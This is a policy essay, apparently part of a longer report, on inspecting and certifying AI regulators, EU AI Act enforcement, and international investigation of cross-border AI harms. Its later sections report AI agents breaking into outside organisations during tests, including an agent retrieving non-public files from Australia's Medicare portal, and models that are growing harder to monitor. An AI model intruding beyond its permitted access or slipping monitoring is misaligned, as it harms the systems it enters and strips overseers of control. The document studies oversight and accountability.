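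Accidents are so rare that it would be hard to tell whether audits prevent them, even by carefully comparing states before and after their audits. Suppose there are two accidents per million departures. A country with 50,000 departures a year would then expect one accident a decade. If an audit halved the risk, researchers might have to wait a very long time to see the effect there, so they would need to combine data from many states. But all of those states were also buying safer planes, which could have reduced accidents too. Disasters caused by AI would be even harder to count, so a certifier might raise regulators' scores for years without knowing whether it had made anyone safer.

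Some indirect evidence supports the trade restrictions. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that the ones most likely to succeed had enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance. ICAO's system works similarly when other states restrict flights, which is probably its most useful lesson for AI.

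Certifying a regulator can miss failures in its particular decisions, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA was one of the most respected aviation regulators in the world, and other regulators accepted its judgement of the plane because of its good general record. But the FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Other regulators stopped relying on the FAA's judgement of the plane only after these deaths. China grounded it within a day or so of the second crash, and many other countries followed before the FAA did.

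### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and Illinois

Private auditors can start work without a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

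An evaluator who works at the company every day could see much more than an inspector who visits for a week. She might hear that a test had gone badly before anyone wrote a report. But the company could restrict or end her access, since only its own promise would guarantee it.

The White House accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also relies on promises. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and Trump's displeasure. The accord would not give foreign governments any right to see the auditor's findings.

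Illinois has an audit law. Such a law can go further than a company's promise by making audits compulsory, specifying what the auditor must examine, and penalizing companies that mislead the auditor. It can also bar a company from replacing an auditor during an audit. But a US state has no power to send auditors to China, and other governments would want to know who chose and paid the auditor.

Shipping has relied on private inspectors for much longer. Many governments let classification societies, which are private or non-profit organisations, inspect ships for them. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it. The Italian society RINA had certified the tanker Erika before it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted the French coast. French courts later held RINA partly responsible. Governments can also have their own officials inspect foreign ships that come into their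 ports.

An international AI body could improve on this by accrediting auditors, assigning them to companies at random, and paying them from a common fund that all developers paid into. It could also repeat some of the auditors' tests and withdraw accreditation from auditors who missed too much. Random assignment would matter more than a long code of ethics, because an auditor would have less reason to please a company that could not hire her again.

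### One biased approval, three ways to catch it

Suppose a regulator has to block any model that can complete more than 20 of 400 hacking tasks without human help. Its staff test a company's new model and count 60 successes. The economy ministry then calls to say that a foreign competitor will release its own model next month. The regulator's director wrongly decides that 45 of the successes depended on human help, which lowers the count to 15 and lets the model pass.

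A direct inspectorate would probably catch this if it were allowed to check the evaluation. If an inspector rescored 50 of the 400 results at random, her sample would include five or six of the director's changes on average. If she and an honest regulator disagreed on 15 per cent of scores, as in the earlier example, she would find about 12 disagreements instead of seven or eight. The total alone might not convince her that something was wrong, but the director's changes would all favour the company. She could then rerun those tasks and object before the release.

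Inspectors with a narrow mandate could miss a small model that turned out to be good at hacking. If they came only to check racks for tampering, as in Belfield's trial inspections, they would find nothing wrong. The model could also comply with the draft treaty's main limits, which are on computation and training methods, although the treaty would let the international body pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

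Checking evaluations would take more staff than counting chips. If each took five people three working weeks, 30 models a year would require 2,250 person-days, or about 23 evaluators who each spent 100 days a year on site, in addition to the 12 or so inspectors making the random visits to clusters. Checking evaluations would also intrude more on sovereignty. Foreign officials would see the complete test records of a model the government wanted to protect, and could publicly contradict its regulator just before an important launch. If they could also block the release, the government would have given up the final decision on it.

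A certifier would be less likely to catch the case, and slower to do so. Suppose it audits each regulator every five years, during which the regulator approves 60 models. If the auditors read ten files at random, they have a one in six chance of picking this model's. Even then, they may find nothing if the director has deleted the original scores. They could notice that one person can change scores without a second signature, or that the ministry can dismiss the director at will. Fixing those weaknesses might prevent the next biased approval, but this model would have been on sale for years.

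But certification would cost much less. For 20 regulators, the certifier would carry out four audits a year. If each audit required six auditors on site for ten working days, the four would take 240 person-days. That would require fewer than three full-time auditors, at the same 100 days a year each. The auditors would see government files rather than model weights. The state would keep control of each decision, though it could lose access to foreign markets if it failed the audit.

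An embedded evaluator might know about the 60 successes before the regulator did. If she could report only to the company and the regulator, and both wanted to release the model, her findings would not stop the release. If the treaty required accredited auditors to send serious findings to the international body as well, other states could know within days. But a government might treat such reports as leaking secrets to foreigners and make them a crime.

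Five evaluators at each of ten developers would come to 50 people, and the companies could pay for them. The international body would need only a small office to choose and supervise them. If the reports stayed in the country, the host state would keep nearly all of its sovereignty, but other states would get almost no assurance.

Of the three, only direct inspectors with the right to rescore results would be likely to catch the biased approval in time and be free to report it. They need not evaluate every model, though. Belfield regards certification and direct inspection as points on a spectrum, and an AI body could combine them by certifying regulators and also repeating a random sample of their tests on the most capable models. Repeating the tests for six of the 30 models each year would take about 450 person-days, or five evaluators, and a regulator that planned to falsify a result would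 face a one in five chance of having that test repeated.

Deciding which states must accept these checks is difficult. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the organisation would monitor companies directly only where the government asked it to, mostly in countries with small AI industries and few experts. States with the leading companies would regulate those companies on their own. Their regulators would have the best staff and the highest scores, but they would also be under the most pressure to let a national company win. A treaty that made repeated tests optional would probably miss the companies that other states worried about most.

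## How EU law divides AI investigations between Brussels and national authorities

The European Union's AI Act subjects leading AI companies to outside checks whether or not their governments agree. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to investigate any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, supervise most other AI products. Each side often needs the other's evidence or officials, so the Act has detailed rules for sharing the work.

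The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. In a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) called the original enforcement arrangement a hybrid and reported researchers' concern that national regulators would enforce the Act unevenly. In July 2026 the EU moved more cases to Brussels through a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026).

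### Which authority supervises what

The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National regulators enforce the rules on systems, with two large exceptions set out in *Article 75*, the European Commission's edition of the amended provision. The AI Office has sole responsibility for a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It also has sole responsibility for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

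National regulators keep some cases even when one company made both the model and the system. These cases involve AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, AI that helps run critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and systems that police forces, border agencies and some financial institutions provide.

The rule about groups stops a developer from choosing its regulator by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. The developer could still change regulators by licensing the model to an independent company, which would then answer to a national authority for the chatbot.

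### Five ways of sharing an investigation

The rule on joint investigations is in the European Commission's *Article 74*. Article 75 contains the other four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who leads | What the other side does | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation, 74(11) | The authorities that take part | The AI Office helps to coordinate | A category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two member states |
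| National help, 75(1b) and (1c) | AI Office | National authorities assist with inspections and other measures on their territory | Whenever necessary, and always if the Office needs a public authority's data or AI system |
| Referral, 75(2a) | AI Office, if it accepts | A national regulator makes a reasoned request, then assists | The Office must answer within four months |
| Supply of information about a model, 75(3) | National regulator | The AI Office obtains the information and passes on what it considers relevant | 30 days |
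| Notice before a ban, 75(1d) | AI Office | The national regulator learns of the plan and may be consulted | Before the Office restricts a system in that country or withdraws it |

National regulators and the Commission may propose joint investigations, but participation is voluntary. When the AI Office conducts its own inspection of a company, the government of the country where the inspection takes place must by law provide officials to help.

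The other three arrangements keep one authority in charge. A regulator that refers a case cannot make the AI Office act on it, although the Office must take "utmost account" of the request and explain any refusal. A regulator that receives notice of a ban cannot veto it. Four months is a long time for software already on sale, because the company could release a new version before the Office decides whether to examine the old one.

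### The AI Office's right of entry

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office its own inspection powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the provision. While the member states were negotiating these powers, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared them to those in competition law, under which the Commission has searched company offices for decades.

The Office's officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records and data, question its staff, and seal rooms and records during the inspection. The Office can also order the company to keep any data the Office needs. Challenge inspections of AI would require this kind of duty to preserve data.

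Before an inspection, the Office must inform the regulator of the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. If the company resists, the national authority must help the Office, and call the police where appropriate. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office applies for it directly. In Australia's chemical inspections, by contrast, only the national inspector can ask for a warrant.

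The judge may check that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Office why it suspects a breach. But the judge cannot demand documents from the Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. These limits make it harder for a national court to protect a local company.

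The AI Office can also ask a national regulator to inspect a company on its behalf. The national officials then use their powers under national law. The Office may instead appoint investigators from national authorities to work with it, if those authorities agree. The IAEA would repeat part of the national officials' work, but Article 75a does not require the Office to do so. The lack of such a requirement is reasonable for most suspected breaches by companies, but it would leave a gap if the national government wanted to protect the company.

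The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so the Office cannot enter a developer's data centre in Texas. It also applies only to AI systems that the Office supervises, not to general-purpose models themselves. The Office examines models under separate powers that do not require entering a building.

### Evaluating the model itself

The AI Office normally begins by asking the developer for documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model if those documents do not show whether the company has complied. The Office may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state. Governments can therefore comment on a planned evaluation, but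 Article 92 does not require their consent.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission demand several kinds of access:

- queries through an API, a connection that lets other programs use the model
- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

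The regulation allows evaluators access that can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees, which is much fuller than inspectors get under managed access at nuclear and chemical sites. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators may only need to question a model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, to find out whether it will explain how to attack a power station, but they may need its weights to check whether it is the model the company documented.

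The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A company that kept the test questions could train its next model to pass the test. It could also work out what the Commission suspected, as an escort can from inspectors' questions.

Using this power leaves the company without its own record of what the evaluators did. If someone later stole the weights, the company would find it harder to show whether the theft happened during the evaluation. A neutral third party could keep a sealed log, to be opened only after a suspected leak, but the regulation does not require one. The evaluators would also struggle to confirm that a company had switched off every log on its own servers, which is one reason for the Commission to build its own secure test environments. It was doing so in September,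 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German news site Heise.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It must first consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Recent work for a developer counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. The company being evaluated may object to an expert in writing but cannot reject one, whereas a state can reject an IAEA inspector.

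National regulators have narrower access. They can see the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system, but they can demand its source code only if they need it to assess the system and other tests have proved insufficient. Brussels therefore has the most intrusive powers under the Act and the greatest need for rare technical skills.

### A chatbot on its developer's own model

Suppose a company based in Dublin offers a chatbot that runs on its own model. People in Belgium complain that it exploits lonely users by pressing them to spend money. The Act prohibits AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and authorities have been able to enforce this ban since August 2026.

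The Belgian regulator cannot bring its own case against the developer, because the same company made the model and the chatbot. Instead, it sends the AI Office a request through Belgium's single point of contact, the office that each state must designate for such matters. The request names the company, describes what happened and identifies the rules it may have broken. If the AI Office receives the request on 1 March, it must answer by 1 July. It can also act sooner or on its own initiative.

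If the Office takes the case, it sends the Irish regulator a copy of each request for information and notifies the regulator before inspecting the Dublin office. If the company keeps the inspectors out, Irish officials must help them. The Office periodically updates the Belgian contact point on the main developments but shares no confidential information. It must notify the Belgian regulator before barring the chatbot from the Belgian market. If the Office concludes that the problem is in the model, it can also consider an evaluation under Article 92.

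The Belgian regulator would keep part of the case if a local pharmacy chain offered the chatbot to its customers. The AI Office has sole responsibility for the developer, but a separate company that only uses the chatbot answers to the national regulator. The two authorities could investigate the same conversations at the same time, with the AI Office examining how the developer built the chatbot and the Belgian regulator examining how the pharmacy used it. If a Belgian ministry also used the chatbot and the AI Office needed the ministry's data, the Belgian regulator would have to assist.

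### A hiring tool on another company's model

Suppose a Spanish company sells a tool for ranking job applicants and builds it on an American developer's model. The Act treats AI for hiring as high-risk. Because two unrelated companies made the tool and the model, the Spanish regulator leads the investigation, unless the tool is part of one of the largest online platforms.

Applicants over 50 complain that the tool ranks them too low. The regulator submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age. If age made no difference, the older applicant would come second in about 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 16. The older applicant comes second in 560, almost four standard deviations above the expected number. The regulator has good evidence of bias, but it does not know whether the cause is the Spanish company's data or the American model.

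The Spanish regulator obtains the tool's documentation and data sets but finds nothing in them that explains the result. The American developer refuses to answer questions about the model. If the regulator has made every appropriate effort to get this information and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

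The Spanish regulator cannot check what the Office left out. Its finding that the tool is biased would be independent, because it ran the test itself, but its explanation of the cause would depend on information from the Office. Nuclear safeguards have the opposite problem, because there the central body worries about relying on national evidence. If an international AI body supplied information to national regulators, it could reduce their problem by showing them a list of what it had withheld.

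The Spanish company can also complain to the Commission about its supplier, the model's developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, which they can use if, for example, the developer fails to provide the information they need. This might help the Spanish company if it faced a fine for a fault in the model.

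If similar tools also caused serious trouble in France and Italy, the three regulators could propose a joint investigation with the Commission. One could run the paired tests, another examine the training data, and the third question employers. The Act does not say how to divide this work or what happens if the participants disagree about the result.

Authorities could not yet pursue the hiring case in full. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules on joint investigations and on supplying model information both concern high-risk systems, so they will be tested little in practice until these duties apply.

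Member states are also behind schedule. They had to designate their contact points by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. A regulator without a working contact point cannot refer the chatbot case in the way the Act prescribes. In August the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

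### Keeping and disclosing secrets

The Act's confidentiality rules, mainly in Article 78, bind the Commission, national regulators and outside experts. A national regulator that receives information about a model from the AI Office must also protect it. The Office may use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act. This limit addresses the fear that inspectors will use what they see in an unrelated case.

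National regulators' duty to report to the Commission and the competition authorities weakens this protection. Each year they must pass on anything they find during market surveillance that might matter for competition law. A company that opened its records to show that its hiring tool was fair could therefore prompt a competition inquiry into its contracts.

The Commission must also show a company the evidence against it before imposing a fine, and some of that evidence may contain another company's secrets. Suppose the AI Office wants to fine a developer whose agents broke into a rival's servers, and the rival has supplied its security logs. The developer receives every document that the Commission's preliminary findings mention, with the rival's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions but may not show them to the developer. The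 developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.

The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers if disclosure would do more harm than good. It can reject a claim that information is secret, but must first give the owner a week to object. An international AI body could adopt most of this procedure, but it would need to decide which lawyers to trust, since a government might consider a rival country's lawyers as much of a risk as that country's engineers.

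### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office first used its powers over models within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One asked leading developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, says the Office had previously been very cooperative with them.

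The most important case concerns the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

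The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November.

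On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings opened in January would come about six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

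The Act may not cover these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale, and the models were being tested when they escaped. But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, and to report serious incidents. Applying the Act to these incidents makes more sense for safety, since an agent that breaks into a company does the same damage whether or not its developer has released it. If the exemption applies, however, the AI Office would have little power over the kind of secret training run that inspectors under an international treaty would most need to find.

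If the companies broke the rules for models, the Commission could fine each of them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

The newest rule bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for enforcing it. The Commission began that day by questioning Apple, Google and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It had also used that law in January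 to investigate Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

In four months, the Commission has mostly asked questions. That is a normal way to begin, but it leaves the AI Office dependent on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have written to EU leaders about this. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing use and test results independently, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. A shortage of staff may make this harder. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain judged the planned staff numbers inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

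### Why the EU is an imperfect precedent

The AI Office can make these demands because EU members agreed, long before the AI Act, that the Commission may take decisions that bind companies and that a common court may overrule governments. If Ireland refused to help with the inspection in Dublin, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually fine a state that ignores its judgments. By contrast, when North Korea and Iran refused inspectors, the IAEA could only report them to the Security Council.

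AI companies also want to sell in the EU's large market. An American developer that refuses the Office access to its weights therefore risks losing its European customers, even though the Office cannot enter its data centres in the United States. An international AI body would have to rely on its members' markets for this leverage. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, which suggests that the United States would not readily give similar powers to a body with wider membership.

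The AI Act is aimed at companies rather than governments, and it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the host government in the hypothetical case had ordered the undeclared training run for its army, the inspectors who found too many chips could not rely on the Act. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic also do not show how the system would work if a member state were determined to protect one of its own companies, because both companies are American.

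A treaty could still copy the parts of the Act that need only ordinary national laws. States could require their regulators to help international inspectors and to answer requests by a fixed date. They could let the international body apply directly to a national judge, and forbid the judge from reconsidering whether an inspection was necessary. But a parliament can repeal such a law during a dispute, and outside the EU probably no court could order the state to restore it.

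## Harm that crosses borders: who leads and who joins the investigation

The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of an enforcement investigation, which is meant to establish whether a company broke a rule and may end in a penalty. A safety investigation is meant to find the causes of a harmful event so that it does not happen again. When a model built in one country causes harm in another, governments have to decide which kind of investigation they want and who should lead it.

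Suppose an engineer at an AI company loosens a network filter because a test is running slowly, and the agent under test breaks into a foreign hospital's computers. An enforcement investigator would ask whether she broke a rule and who approved the change. A safety investigator would ask why the filter slowed the test so much, why no alarm went off, and whether other developers use the same filter. Both would want the same logs, but the engineer would speak much more freely to someone who cannot use her answers to punish her or her employer.

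### The response to Grok

In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began carrying out users' requests to undress people in photographs. Many of the resulting images appeared on Musk's social network, X, and some showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

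Authorities in Asia, Europe and the Americas reacted within about two months. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists most of their measures, and PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026) describes the British media regulator's powers:

| Authority | What it did | What it could do to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily | Cut off users in the country |
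| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Investigated X | Fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of global revenue, or ask a court to block it |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents on Grok and investigated | Fine it under the Digital Services Act |
| French prosecutors | Widened an existing inquiry and searched X's Paris offices | Bring criminal charges |
| India | Demanded compliance reports | Take legal action at home |
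| Brazil's chief prosecutor | Gave X five days to stop the images | Take legal action at home |
| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Sue under state law |

Even within Britain, no single regulator could investigate the whole affair. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. But Ofcom could not investigate xAI, which runs the separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. In February, The Independent's *Data regulator investigating X over sexual images created by Grok chatbot* reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, had then opened an investigation of both companies.

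The European Commission can investigate X on a different basis, because the Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its own services. According to Vergnolle, none of the three yearly assessments X had filed mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough connected to it that X should have assessed it. On 3 December 2026 she was still waiting for the result of the Commission's investigation. The order to keep documents on Grok runs only to the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, so the Commission would have to extend it to protect the evidence after that.

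The authorities seem to have shared little. The ICO said it was working closely with Ofcom and regulators abroad, but did not say what evidence they exchanged. Some of the best early evidence of the problem's scale came from outside researchers. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days and found that 53 per cent of the images in its study showed people in "minimal attire". Anyone could use that figure, but a regulator would need other evidence to establish when xAI had learned of the problem or which safeguards it had switched off.

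xAI responded by blocking sexualised images of real people only in countries where they are illegal. *Just Security* treats this as proof that the global response failed. That is partly unfair to the regulators, since countries disagree about sexual images of adults, and no amount of coordination would have given Ofcom power over users in Texas. The stronger criticism is that each authority had to put the same factual questions to the same company. One team could have asked them once, and each authority could then have applied its own law to the answers.

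### Joint investigations by privacy regulators

Privacy regulators have already worked like this. In July 2020 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) and the ICO opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI, an American company that had collected more than three billion pictures of people from the web and built a tool that identifies a face in a photograph. The two regulators relied on a memorandum between their offices and on a cooperation arrangement of the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy regulators. The Assembly's arrangement is not legally binding, so either regulator could have left.

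The ICO and its Australian counterpart gathered evidence together but decided separately how to respond, because each had its own law to apply, according to SCL's *ICO and Australian Information Commissioner conclude joint investigation into Clearview AI*. Each also separately examined how its own country's police had used the tool. On 14 October 2021, Australia's commissioner found that Clearview had breached Australians' privacy, according to OAIC's *Our international work*. She ordered the company to stop collecting their images and destroy those it had, but would have had to ask a court to impose a fine. The ICO could impose one itself, and that November it proposed £17 million. It later reduced the fine to £7.55 million and ordered Clearview to delete the images of people in the UK, according to IAPP's *ICO lowers Clearview AI fine to 7.55M GBP*.

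Clearview appealed in both countries. It dropped its Australian appeal in August 2023, so the order stood. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine that October. By then Clearview sold its service only to police forces, security agencies and their contractors outside Britain, and the tribunal held that British data protection law did not cover this. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. More than five years after the two regulators began their investigation, it was still unsettled whether the British regulator had the power to punish the company.

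The ICO's investigation with Canada's privacy commissioner was much quicker. In 2023 a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into accounts at 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. Information about nearly seven million people ended up for sale online. The two regulators announced a joint investigation on 10 June 2024, which the ICO (2024) said would combine both offices' resources and expertise. Canada's privacy law lets its commissioner share evidence with a foreign counterpart only under a written arrangement that restricts how the evidence is used and keeps it confidential.

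The regulators asked whether 23andMe had properly protected the data and adequately notified them and its customers of the breach, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. In March 2025 the ICO proposed a fine of £4.59 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UK Information Commissioner’s Office issued provisional findings and proposed fine to 23andMe*. In June it fined the company £2.31 million for the breach, which affected 155,592 UK residents, according to ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025). The fine came to about £15 per affected resident. Canada had about twice as many victims, but its commissioner had no power to impose a similar penalty, according to CP24's *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed* (2025).

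The regulators' unequal powers did no obvious harm to the 23andMe case. Canada's commissioner might not have reached his findings as quickly alone, and the ICO's fine at least made the company pay something. Cooperation would be harder if one regulator could fine an AI company billions while its partner's government wanted the company to invest in its country. The partner might then hold back evidence, or the company might refuse to talk to either regulator.

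No American regulator took part in either joint investigation, although both companies were American. The British, Australian and Canadian regulators could investigate without one because the companies answered at least some of their questions and much of the relevant evidence was visible from outside. If an AI agent misbehaves during a test inside a company, the developer may hold almost all the evidence, and investigators will need help from the developer's home government.

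### How Annex 13 assigns roles after a plane crash

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. It must notify four other countries as quickly as it can: those where the plane is registered, where the airline is based, where the plane was designed and where it was built. Each may appoint an "accredited representative", who can bring advisers, including from the airline and the manufacturer.

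Accredited representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence, attend when the flight recorders are read and take part in discussions of the findings. The leading country sends them a draft report and normally gives their governments 60 days to comment. It must either change the report or, if a government wishes, attach the comments. The leading country should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If the report is late, it should publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

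Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any court case must be separate. The annex also restricts what a country may do with cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation. However, a court or another designated authority can release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

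The case of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 shows how safety and criminal investigations can run side by side. The plane was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Ukraine was entitled to lead the safety investigation but had a war in the area, so it asked the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens, to take over. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had destroyed the plane, and criticised Ukraine for leaving the airspace open. It left the question of who had fired the missile to a separate criminal team from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

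The country leading an investigation does not always include its partners' views in the final report. After the Boeing 737 MAX crash of March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation and sent the flight recorders to France because it lacked the equipment to read them. American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the plane. They thought the Ethiopian draft gave too little attention to how the crew had responded. Ethiopia left their latest comments out of the final report, so the Americans published the comments themselves. Readers could then compare the two accounts, bearing in mind that Ethiopia had an airline to protect and the United States had a manufacturer.

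### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

An AI incident of June 2026 is simple enough to test these roles on. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. It got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament:

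| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public files from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after searching through old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
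| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government publishes the terms of a "rapid review" |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations |

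The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. At the hearing, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

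In its *Terms of Reference* for Australia's review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked officials to examine the country's laws, its reporting rules, the duties of AI companies and the security of government networks. It did not ask them to find out why the model had misbehaved, so the review was not a safety investigation in Annex 13's sense. The government has also withheld the full report, for what Albanese said were national security reasons, so other countries can learn little from it beyond the recommendations.

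There was no criminal investigation either. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prosecutors would have had trouble anyway, because hacking laws usually require that somebody meant to break in. One of the accepted recommendations was to consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit this offence if it failed to take reasonable precautions, even if nobody there wanted the agent to break in.

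### Annex 13's roles in the Medicare case

If Annex 13 had covered AI, Australia would have led an investigation and the United States would have joined it:

| Role in aviation | Equivalent in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Country where the accident happened (leads) | Australia, which runs the portal |
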